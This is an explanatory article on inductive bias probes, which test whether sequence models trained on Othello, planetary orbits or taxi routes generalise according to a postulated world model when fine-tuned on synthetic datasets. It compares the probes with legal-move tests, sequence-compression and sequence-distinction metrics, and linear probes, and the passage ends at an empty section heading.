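# Inductive bias probes: testing a model for a postulated world model by fine-tuning it on synthetic data

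## What the test measures and why accurate prediction is not enough

An inductive bias probe tests how a trained neural network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. Researchers start with a hypothesis about the structure behind the network's training data, such as the board behind a list of game moves. They invent many small learning tasks whose answers depend only on that structure, fine-tune a copy of the network on each task, and check whether the copies' predictions on new inputs follow the structure too. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) introduced the test and showed that networks that predict planetary orbits or legal moves in the board game Othello very accurately can still do poorly on the test.

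### Sequence models and their training

A neural network uses a large number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. A sequence model is a neural network whose input is an ordered list of items, called tokens, such as the words of a sentence, the moves of a game, or the successive positions of a planet. It is usually trained on next-token prediction, in which it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the list so far. The data already contain the correct next token, so nobody has to label them.

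Developers usually train models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining, for general-purpose systems, as a stage in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns broad patterns. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower dataset, such as radiological images. The probe relies on the difference in scale. Vafa and his co-authors pretrained their Othello models on 20 million games and fine-tuned them on datasets of 100 examples. That is far too few to teach a network the rules, so if its predictions after fine-tuning are consistent with the board, it must have learned most of the game's structure in pretraining.

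### Kepler, Newton and the idea of a state

The test is motivated by a comparison between Johannes Kepler and Isaac Newton. In the 17th century Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicted orbits with great precision, but it did not explain why planets move that way and was of no use for anything except orbits. Newton's laws used masses, relative positions and relative velocities. He could derive Kepler's ellipses from them, and the same laws also covered the path of a cannonball and the moon's pull on the tides. Kepler and Newton "both had models that worked really well on one task", as Vafa put it in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), but only Newton's also worked on other tasks.

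*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a network could continue an orbit. A Keplerian network fits an ellipse to all the earlier points and extends the curve. A Newtonian network computes the gravitational force from the current state and steps the planet forward, which requires only the last two positions if the time step is short. Both methods can predict the next position well, so accurate predictions are little evidence of which one a network uses.

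Vafa and his co-authors define a *world model* as a set of states, Φ, and a mapping φ that assigns each input x to one state φ(x). The state is whatever is relevant about the input under the hypothesis. For Othello, x is a list of moves, Φ is the set of possible boards, and φ(x) is the board that results from playing those moves. Different lists that lead to the same board have the same state. For orbits, x is the record of positions so far, and φ(x) is the Newtonian state, which consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

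A world model in this sense is a researcher's postulate about the domain, and it makes no reference to the inside of any network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the phrase differently in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, reserving it for cases in which a simple function maps the network's internal activity onto a simplified picture of the world. They argue that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that program has a model of the game. Vafa and his co-authors share the concern that accurate prediction is not enough, but they address it by testing how a network learns new tasks.

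### Legal moves without the board

Othello illustrates the problem. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only a token for each square played, with no rules or picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. They also tried removing all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, which cut out a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised transcripts.

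Accurate prediction of legal moves in Othello does not show that a network is tracking the board. Suppose two boards differ in a single square, with Black to move. One row reads empty, white, white, black on the first board and empty, white, black, black on the second. Suppose also that Black's only legal move on either board is the empty square in that row. Playing there leaves all four squares black on both boards, so the boards are identical from then on. A predictor that treated them as the same board would make no error because of it, on this move or any later one.

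If the network is then trained to report which colour holds more discs in that row, the correct answer is white for the first board and black for the second. The new task depends on a distinction that move prediction never required. Vafa et al. saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned models to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong in places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

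The second gap is between perfect and nearly perfect prediction. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model identifies the legal next tokens exactly after every possible sequence, it also generates exactly the legal continuations of every length. A model that is only nearly exact has no such guarantee. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns of height n until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. Suppose a model ignores the game and gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every move. There are (n+1)⁷ possible states, and in n⁷ of them every column has room, so every move the model might output is legal. That is 99.3% of states when n = 1,000, but 34% with the six rows of an ordinary board. The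 model holds no information about the board in either case, and it scores higher on the tall board only because fewer states have a full column.

### Why a learner needs an inductive bias

If accuracy on the original task cannot show whether a network has learned the postulated world model, one alternative is to watch how the network learns. The term *foundation model* usually refers to a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many further tasks, as in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Vafa et al. instead define it by the adaptation, as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset D of input–output pairs and returns a prediction function m̂_D, which gives an output for every input. A pretrained network together with a fine-tuning procedure qualifies, even if its pretraining data came from one board game. So does a language model that receives D as part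 of its prompt.

The data alone do not determine which function such an algorithm should return. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, and 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign each string an output of 0 or 1. (This example adapts one in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021).) If the dataset labels 000 with 0, and 010 and 100 with 1, five inputs remain unlabelled, so 2⁵ = 32 functions fit the data perfectly. For any one of those five inputs, 16 of these functions give 0 and 16 give 1.

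However a learner fills in the five blanks, it gets all five right under exactly one of the 32 functions, four right under five of them, three under ten, two under ten, one under five, and none under the last. A careful statistical method and a perverse one therefore both average two and a half right out of five, the same as coin flips.

This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms, the first has lower error on unseen inputs for, loosely speaking, "as many" target functions as the second does. This holds even if the first algorithm selects the method that did best on held-out data and the second selects the one that did worst.

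The theorem averages over all functions equally, which amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that real datasets are highly structured and that neural networks favour simple patterns, which is a large part of why they work. These are good objections to the claim that all algorithms are equally good, but they don't refute the weaker claim that the probe needs, which is that no procedure that works from data alone succeeds in every situation. Each procedure must therefore favour some functions over others. A learner's *inductive bias* is the kind of function it tends to produce when limited data leave many possible.

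Goldblum and colleagues also found the preference for simplicity in untrained language models with random weights. Some inductive bias therefore comes from the design of the network, not from pretraining. This is a good reason to run the same test on untrained networks for comparison, as Vafa and colleagues did.

### A world model as a restriction on functions

The probe's central idea is that a world model also favours some functions over others, because it rules out every function that gives different outputs for two inputs in the same state. If we postulate that only the first two digits of the eight strings matter, there are four states, and only 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 functions give the same output for strings in the same state. The three labels above then leave two functions instead of 32. A rival world model might have two states, one for strings with an odd number of 1s and one for strings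 with an even number. It allows four functions, of which the same three labels leave one.

| Input | Label in the data | If the first two digits are the state | If odd or even is the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | none | 0 or 1, same as 111 | 0 |
| 111 | none | 0 or 1, same as 110 | 1 |

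Both hypotheses fit the data without error, but they disagree on 001, 011 and 101. A learner's predictions for those three strings are evidence about which structure, if either, guides how it generalises. If a network has learned the first world model in a form it can apply to new tasks, it should tend to return one of that model's two functions and rarely any of the other 30.

The entries for 110 and 111 show why the probe does not score accuracy. Under the first hypothesis, neither string has a single correct output, and either value is acceptable as long as both strings receive the same one. One dataset is also weak evidence, because a learner could find an acceptable function by luck, or return the same output for every input and so never separate two inputs in the same state.

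The probe therefore repeats the same test on many small datasets. The researcher states a world model and draws a dataset that is *consistent* with it, meaning that every output is a function of the input's state. If there are finitely many states, a simple method is to assign each one a 0 or a 1 at random. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained network on the dataset, records its predictions on held-out inputs, and starts again with new random outputs. Vafa and his co-authors used 100 datasets. The researcher then compares the predictions across all the copies. Inputs in the same state should receive the same prediction, and inputs in different states should often receive different ones. For outputs that vary continuously, such as forces, the researcher uses a graded comparison instead of checking whether predictions are the same.

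### What the test observes

The test measures how a model behaves after adaptation. Vafa and his co-authors chose it over methods that look inside the network, such as linear probes (which try to read the state off its internal activity), because they considered internal mechanisms hard to interpret and thought they may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. They also chose it over tests of a fixed model's outputs on one task, because people use foundation models as tools for new tasks. The choice seems right given that aim. However, a poor score directly shows only that the fine-tuned copies did not generalise according to the postulated states. Concluding that the network has no internal representation of those states requires a further inference.

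A model can fail a behavioural test and still contain the world model being tested for. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined a network trained on random walks through Manhattan. The 2024 paper on implicit world models had concluded from the network's illegal turns that it was very far from recovering the street map. The re-examination found a highly faithful map inside the network, which made illegal turns mostly because it lost track of its position on that map. This does not refute any result of an inductive bias probe, since the earlier evidence came from the outputs of a fixed model. But the probe also infers mechanism from behaviour, and fine-tuning adds another way for that inference to fail. A network might represent the board well, and a hundred examples might still fail to connect that representation to the new output.

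## Choosing between this probe and other tests for a world model

An inductive bias probe requires a hundred or so rounds of fine-tuning, so a simpler test is preferable if it would answer the question. Researchers commonly check whether a network's predicted moves are legal, compare the longer continuations it allows after different inputs, or try to read the state from its internal activity. None of these three tests changes the network's weights, so they can't show how the network would learn a new task, but researchers don't always need to know that.

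### Legal moves

The legal-move test gives a network a partial game and checks whether the rules allow its most probable next token. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a small transformer on chess games in a notation that writes each move as two squares, so that f1b5 means "the piece on f1 goes to b5". A tester can therefore ask about a particular piece by adding f1 alone after a list of complete moves. The network's next token is then a destination for the piece on f1. If that piece is a bishop and the network outputs g1, it has probably failed to track the type of piece, since bishops move diagonally. If it outputs g2 and a pawn of the same colour stands there, it has probably failed to track the pawn.

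The researchers tested 1,000 positions, each more than 50 moves into an unseen game. After training on 200,000 games, the network chose a legal destination 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player moved next, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could have moved. With 15,000 training games, the figures were 74.0% and 65.5%. A stricter version of the test covers all the legal destinations. If a piece has five, for example, the score is the share of the network's top five choices that are legal. The best-trained network of this kind scored only 85.6%.

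Toshniwal and colleagues expected that drop, because human players make sensible moves and the network had learned from human games. A network can therefore score lower for following its training data too closely, even if it tracks the board correctly. Something similar may have happened in Othello, where the network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, much more often than the one trained on random games. But the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from (about 112,000), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of strategy.

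The legal-move test is quick, and a poor score is clear evidence that a network does not apply the rules reliably. A good score is weaker evidence because many states allow the same next moves, as the Othello and Connect-4 examples showed.

### Continuations of any length

Looking further ahead solves part of this problem, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s explains why. A deterministic finite automaton is a finite set of states with a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or forbids the token. Two sequences are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. The theorem states that an automaton for a set of legal sequences exists exactly when there are finitely many groups of equivalent sequences, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per group. For any two of its states, therefore, at least one continuation is legal from one but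 not the other.

For example, on a line with four positions, R moves one step right, L moves one step left, and a move off either end is illegal. Positions 2 and 3 both allow L and R, so a legal-move test cannot distinguish them. A test of two-move sequences can, because RR is legal from position 2 but illegal from position 3.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) turned this into two measurements. *Sequence compression* tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same state. If every game on the line starts at position 1, R and RLR both lead to position 2, so a network should treat them alike. *Sequence distinction* uses two sequences that reach different states, such as R and RR, and compares the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second with those the network allows. Recall is the share of these legal continuations that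 the network also allows after the first sequence but not the second. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

Both measurements are necessary. A network that always gives L and R a probability of one half each allows every continuation of every sequence, so it has perfect compression but zero recall.

Trained networks give almost every token some probability, so the researchers counted a token as allowed if its probability was above 1%. There are too many continuations to check them all, so for compression they sampled 30 that the network allowed after the first sequence in a pair and checked whether it also allowed them after the second. A single failure gave the pair a score of zero.

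They applied the metrics to networks trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". The state was the current intersection and the destination. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

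| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks have excellent scores in the first two columns. The random-walk network also scored 100% on compression when the researchers considered only the next turn, but 50% when they considered longer continuations.

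These differences affected how well the networks handled detours. When the researchers simulated detours by replacing 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

The researchers also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. This map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent, rather than that the network was just making occasional errors. This inference relies on occasional errors being random. Beckmann and colleagues later found that, even in pairs that failed the compression test, the network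 had internally identified the correct shared intersection and went wrong further along the route.

In Othello, the metrics separated two networks that both scored well on legal moves. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. The metrics need only a network's outputs, so the researchers could also apply a version to commercial language models through prompts. GPT-4 solved all of their small seating puzzles when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21.

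The main restriction is that the postulated world model must be a finite automaton. This suits board games and street maps but excludes planetary orbits, whose states vary continuously.

### Reading the state from internal activity

A linear probe uses weighted sums of the numbers inside one layer of a network to guess part of the state, such as whether a board square is black, white or empty. The researcher trains the probe on inputs with known states and leaves the network fixed. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the information is present at that layer in a simple form.

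The answer can depend heavily on how the researcher describes the state. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to label each Othello square as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. This was little better than the error rate of about 27% for probes on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

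Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. The best linear probe was right 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white. The likely reason is that "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn. A linear probe can add a contribution for whose turn it is, but it cannot use the turn to reverse the meaning of another signal.

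Both teams agreed that the network represents the board, and the second result corrected only the description of how it does so. Without the nonlinear probe, though, the failure of the first linear probes could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the network didn't represent the board. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem, as Vafa and colleagues pointed out in 2025, because it uses only whether two inputs are in the same state. Two games whose boards match when the pieces are labelled black and white also match when they are labelled "mine" and "yours", provided the same player is to move.

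A more powerful probe carries the opposite risk. The board is a function of the moves, so the probe could in principle compute the board itself if it is complex enough. Li and colleagues' control makes this unlikely in their case, since the nonlinear probe was wrong about 25% of the time on the network with random weights.

An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers can edit the network's activity and see whether its output changes. Nanda and colleagues changed the internal record of one square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a vector at each layer, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board to predict moves, though it may not use the board alone. In the second half of the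 game, the correct set of moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty.

An edit of this kind also tests the network only on the task it already performs, and fine-tuning may not use the same representation. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes an example with BERT, a language model from 2018. Classifiers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal activity with over 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, a model based on BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In the fine-tuning data, the first sentence did imply the second in 90% of the pairs with this sort of overlap, so the shortcut usually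 worked.

### Earlier tests that used fine-tuning

Language researchers addressed this gap several years before the 2025 probe by fine-tuning models on deliberately ambiguous data. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced MSGS, a collection of such tasks. Each of its 20 main tasks pairs a linguistic rule, such as "the main verb ends in -ing", with a superficial one, such as "the sentence contains *the*".

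The two rules always agree in the training data, so a model can learn either one and make no errors there. "The cats who eat mice are purring" satisfies both rules and has the label 1, while "Cats who are eating mice purr" satisfies neither and has the label 0. Each test sentence satisfies only one rule. "Cats who eat mice are purring" satisfies the linguistic rule, and "The cats who are eating mice purr" satisfies the superficial one.

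The score is the correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic labels on these test sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the superficial one. With equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, a model that follows the linguistic rule on 90% of each kind scores 0.8.

The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, so a model cannot succeed by recognising a template. There are also nine control tasks, each with a single rule and no ambiguity. If a model could not learn a rule in its control task, the researchers excluded its results for that rule, since a model cannot rely on a feature it cannot detect.

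They ran 3,471 rounds of fine-tuning on 13 versions of the language model RoBERTa. Twelve were pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the public version on about 30 billion. Most of the models, including many with little pretraining, passed most of the controls. But only the 30-billion-word model showed a consistent preference for linguistic rules on fully ambiguous data, and even that model often chose the superficial rule.

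The researchers then replaced a few training examples with ones that supported only the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to that rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples were of this kind, whereas models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. The models therefore learned to detect these features during pretraining long before they learned to prefer them.

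The method spread to other settings. The 2023 BabyLM contest, for language models trained on small amounts of text, used 11 of the MSGS tasks, according to *Mini Minds* (2023). *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) studied the same question in training with rewards. It also cites work in which GPT-3 showed a clear preference between features when its prompt contained the ambiguous examples.

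Lovering and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would adopt. They measured how hard each feature was to extract as the number of bits needed to communicate its labels to someone who had the model's representation. In one experiment, they trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers in which the number 2 always appeared with the feature that determined the label. They then added some sequences that contained a 2 without that feature.

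When the real feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, the network learned the right rule with only 0.1% of such sequences. When the real feature was that the first and last numbers matched, which took about a thousand times as many bits, the network still failed with a large share of them. Pretrained language models showed the same relationship between how easily a feature can be extracted and how much the model uses it.

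This makes probes more informative than the BERT example alone would suggest. The important property is how easily a feature can be extracted compared with its rivals, and plain accuracy is a poor measure of this. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) went further by redefining probing as a measurement of inductive bias. It uses Bayesian evidence, which is roughly the probability that a representation and a simple classifier assign to the correct labels, averaged over the classifier's possible settings.

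In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate a different kind of inductive bias, which comes from the training procedure. Training often stops at weights that do not minimise the error on the training data, so they ask what extra penalty would make those weights optimal.

Suppose a model has one weight w, its error is ½(w − 3)², and training stops at w = 2. The error's slope there is −1 and the slope of a penalty ½λw² is 2λ, so the two cancel if λ = 0.5. The method estimates the penalty in this way for all of a network's weights at once. It recovered penalties that researchers had deliberately added, and it estimated the effect of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Such a result describes a preference for certain weights, such as small ones, but does not show whether the network groups Othello games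 by board.

### Matching the test to the question

The 2025 inductive bias probe shares its basic idea with MSGS, but it doesn't require the researcher to think of a rival rule in advance, as MSGS does because it compares two specific rules. However, the inductive bias probe's scores include no equivalent of the MSGS control tasks, so a researcher who gets a low score should add one, for instance by training a linear probe for the same state.

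The inductive bias probe is the right choice for someone who plans to adapt a network to new tasks with little data and wants to know whether it will generalise according to a particular structure. The compression and distinction metrics are closer to the intended use of a network that will only continue games or routes.

| Question | Test | What a result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the network's next move legal? | Legal-move test | Whether it separates states with the same legal moves |
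| Do the continuations it allows depend on the state? | Compression and distinction metrics | Whether errors come from a bad map or from losing track of the position |
| Is the state easy to read from its internal activity? | Linear probe | Whether the network uses it |
| Which of two rules does it prefer when the examples fit both? | Fine-tuning on ambiguous data, as in MSGS | Whether it would prefer some third rule |
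| Does it generalise by state when it learns new tasks? | Inductive bias probe | Whether a network that fails lacks the state or does not use it |

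## Stating the world model and generating the synthetic datasets

Before fine-tuning, the tester must specify the set of states Φ, the mapping φ from inputs to states, a set G of admissible functions from state to output, a distribution over datasets, and a distribution over test inputs. G narrows the earlier definition of a consistent dataset by requiring that a single function g in G satisfy y = g(φ(x)) for every input x and output y in the dataset.

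The table lists Vafa and colleagues' 2025 choices for two domains. The line domain is the earlier world of L and R moves, with five positions and a third token for staying put. In MIT's article, Vafa compares it to a frog hopping along a row of lily pads and calling out each move.

| Choice | Line with five positions | Planetary orbits |
|---|---|---|
| States, Φ | Positions 1 to 5 | Six numbers covering masses, relative position and relative velocity |
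| Mapping, φ | Start at 1, add 1 for each R, subtract 1 for each L | The Newtonian state at a given point of the orbit |
| Admissible functions, G | Every function from position to 0 or 1 | Linear functions of the state |
| Datasets | 100 move sequences, with a random 0 or 1 for each position | 100 orbits, with one labelled point from each |
| Test inputs | Other random move sequences | Held-out orbits |

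### Reasons for each choice

Φ should contain everything relevant and nothing else. If the tester added the number of moves so far to the state of the line, a model that sensibly ignored that number would score lower for failing to distinguish states. Leaving out something relevant would instead penalize a model for distinguishing inputs that have the same state. The Othello state in the 2025 experiments, for example, is the 64-square board, which omits whose turn it is. This should rarely matter, because the number of discs shows whose turn it is unless a player has had to pass.

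G expresses what the tester assumes about how outputs depend on the state. If there are finitely many states, G can include every function, because the tester can compare inputs in the same state. That doesn't work for orbits, because two orbits almost never share the same state. The tester needs a narrower G that constrains the outputs of nearby states. One option is the set of K-Lipschitz functions, whose outputs for any two states differ by at most K times the distance between those states. If K = 2 and a labelled state has the output 0.5, a state 0.1 away must have an output between 0.3 and 0.7.

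The datasets should cover the range over which the state varies. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (*The Observer Effect in World Models*, 2026) replicated the experiment in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their orbit model to predict forces. The star's mass varied widely in the pretraining data but was always 1.0 in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the network encoded speed and radius less clearly than before, while its encoding of mass was just as clear. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data. Force prediction was a separate task from the 100 synthetic datasets, but the same precaution applies to them.

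The test inputs must include enough pairs in the same state. This is easy on the line. Vafa and colleagues took 1,000 random sequences of 100 moves, cut each one off after every move to get 100,000 inputs, and sampled 2,000 of them. That gives about two million pairs, roughly a fifth of which end at the same position. It is harder in Othello, because random games seldom reach the same board beyond the opening.

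### The recipe for finite states

1. Draw 100 inputs at random and use φ to find the state of each.
2. Flip a fair coin for each state, and give the result to every input in that state.
3. Repeat with new inputs and new coin flips until there are 100 datasets.

Suppose the coin flips for positions 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The sequences RR and RRLR both end at position 3, so both have the label 1, while RRR ends at position 4 and has the label 0. In the next dataset, position 3 might have the label 0, but RR and RRLR will still share a label.

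If each state's label is an independent coin flip, any two states receive different labels in half of the datasets on average, so adjacent positions are as likely to differ as the two ends of the line.

### The recipe for continuous states

1. Draw 100 orbits and compute the six-number state at every point.
2. Draw 50 sets of six random weights from a standard normal distribution. Each set turns a state into one number, the weighted sum of its six components.
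3. Keep the set of weights that best preserves the distances between states.
4. Choose one point at random from each orbit and use its weighted sum as the label.
5. Repeat until there are 100 datasets.

The third step uses the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely. For example, suppose there are three states, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 3). A and B are closest together, at a distance of 1, followed by A and C at 3, and B and C at about 3.2. The weights (−1, 2) turn the states into 0, −1 and 6. The distances become 1, 6 and 7, which are in the same order, so the correlation is 1. The weights (2, 1) give 0, 2 and 3, so B and C go from the most distant pair to the closest, and the correlation is −0.5.

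A single number cannot preserve all the information in six, and a badly chosen projection gives similar labels to very different states. Choosing the best of 50 projections reduces this problem, but the choice depends on the units. In the simulated solar systems, planets orbit at up to 42 times the distance between the Earth and the sun, while their masses are at most a thousandth of the sun's. If the tester measures distances between states in these units, position affects them far more than planetary mass does, and the selection favours weights that preserve differences in position. The tester should therefore decide how to scale each component before computing distances.

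Relabelling Othello discs as "mine" and "yours" does not affect the probe, but the choice of coordinates for a continuous state does. A linear function of a planet's x and y coordinates is generally not a linear function of its distance and angle from the sun. A probe for continuous states therefore tests for a particular description of the state as well as for the information in it.

### The permutation trap in Othello

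Every Othello move fills one empty square, so two games can reach the same board only if their moves filled the same squares, making one list of moves a permutation of the other. For example, the opening f5, f6, e6 leads to the same board as e6, f6, f5.

The reverse does not always hold, because the order of the moves can change which discs a player captures. The moves f5, f4, d3, f6 leave a black disc on e5, but f5, f6, d3, f4 leave a white one. White's move to f6 captures the disc on e5 only if White still holds d4, which Black captures by playing d3.

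Randomly sampled games very rarely include two sequences that have the same moves in a different order but lead to different boards. In such a sample, two sequences almost certainly reach the same board if and only if they are permutations of each other, so a model that recorded which squares were full but not the colours of the discs would appear to have an inductive bias towards the board.

To keep a model from distinguishing final boards by which squares are filled, Vafa and colleagues generated every valid ten-move opening and randomly chose a board that many of them reach. They collected all valid permutations of the moves that lead to it, which produced 210 openings that fill the same ten squares.

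The fix works for complete openings, but the researchers also cut each opening off after every move, giving 2,100 inputs. Inputs of different lengths have different numbers of discs, so a record of which squares are occupied still distinguishes them. If the tester draws pairs from all 2,100 inputs, about nine in ten pairs have different lengths. A model that ignored colour could treat all inputs with the same board alike and still distinguish at least 90% of the pairs with different boards.

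Comparing only inputs that are permutations of each other would be safer. The tester should also remove duplicates, because any deterministic model gives identical inputs identical predictions. Black has four legal first moves, so the 210 one-move inputs include at most four different ones.

### Whether the input determines the state

φ is a function, so each input must have exactly one state. On the line, this holds because every sequence starts at position 1. If the frog could start anywhere, a single R could leave it at position 2, 3, 4 or 5, and only a longer sequence such as RRRR would show that it must be at position 5.

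The definition of a faithful model in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) requires the model's internal representation to determine the state only after some minimum number of observations. An orbit needs at least two positions, since one position doesn't give the velocity. The model also needs the length of the time step, which the first token of each sequence gives in the 2025 data. A tester should leave out inputs that are too short to determine the state.

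Sometimes even a long record of observations cannot identify the hidden state. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) describes an artificial world with two hidden variables, in which one part of each observation is a noisy version of their sum modulo 3. Adding 1 to the first variable and subtracting 1 from the second leaves every sum unchanged, so the sums alone cannot identify either variable. Each observation therefore also includes a noisy copy of one variable. Similarly, an orbit may reveal little about the planet's mass.

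If the input doesn't determine part of the state, no learner can predict labels that depend on that part, so a low score is no evidence against the model. A model can also fail to learn something that its data do reveal. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) gives an example in which a model could estimate a number only by combining evidence over a whole sequence. Estimating it would have improved next-token prediction by only about 0.3%, and a model trained only on next-token prediction did not store the number in any form the study's probes could read. The same kind of model learned the number when it also had to predict it directly. This was one exploratory experiment, but it shows why the tester should first establish that the state can be recovered from the input. A low score then reflects what the model learned in pretraining, or what fine-tuning did with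 it, rather than a gap in the data.

### States that the dataset leaves out

A hundred examples almost always include all five positions on the line, because even the two end positions, which are the least common, each account for about 15% of inputs. Othello has far more states, so any small dataset will miss most of them. With 1,000 equally common states, for instance, 100 examples leave about 90% without a label.

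The coin flips for other states can't be used to predict the flip for a missing one, so either prediction is acceptable if it is consistent within the state, as with 110 and 111 in the earlier example. The oracle, a comparison model that is given the true state, is defined as the function in G that best fits the dataset. When G contains every function, many functions fit equally well and differ only on the missing states, so this definition doesn't determine the prediction for those states either.

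This affects the score for distinguishing states. A learner might identify all 1,000 states perfectly, remember every label it was given, and predict 0 whenever it has no label. Every function it learns would be consistent with the world model. Yet its predictions for two inputs in different states would differ only about 9% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin flips themselves. Its default guess would lower its score even though it identifies every state.

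A tester can avoid this by scoring only the states that appear in the dataset, or by reporting scores for labelled and unlabelled states separately. Adding examples also helps, though it gives the model more chance to learn the structure during fine-tuning. The problem is much smaller for orbits, because a linear function of six numbers has only six weights, or seven with a constant. A hundred varied examples are enough to determine these weights, which then fix the function's value for every other state.

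### Random labels and smooth functions

Labels assigned by coin flip don't depend on how similar the states are. Of the 32 ways to label five positions on a line with 0s and 1s, only 10 change value at most once along the line. Most of the other 22 will be harder to learn for a learner biased towards giving neighbouring positions the same label, even if it represents all five positions correctly.

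The relevant similarities are those between the network's internal representations, which may differ from the ones a tester would expect. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the Manhattan intersections in their taxi model into 104 groups according to which moves were legal. For 91% of intersections, the model's internal representation was more similar to the average for its own group than to the average for any other. This helps with navigation, since a model that confuses two intersections in the same group will still choose a legal move. But random labels require the model to separate intersections that it represents as similar, and 100 examples may be too few to teach it this.

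Random labels are still useful because a natural task often has a shortcut. For example, a model could report which player has more discs by keeping approximate counts, without knowing where the discs are. Random labels for whole boards rule this out. They fairly test whether a model can use the state for any task at all, but they are stricter than necessary for a tester who only cares about tasks in which similar states have similar answers. That tester should choose a smoother G and restrict the oracle in the same way, so that the comparison is fair. Running both versions would help distinguish a model that does not use the state from one that uses it only for smooth functions.

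### The need to name a world model

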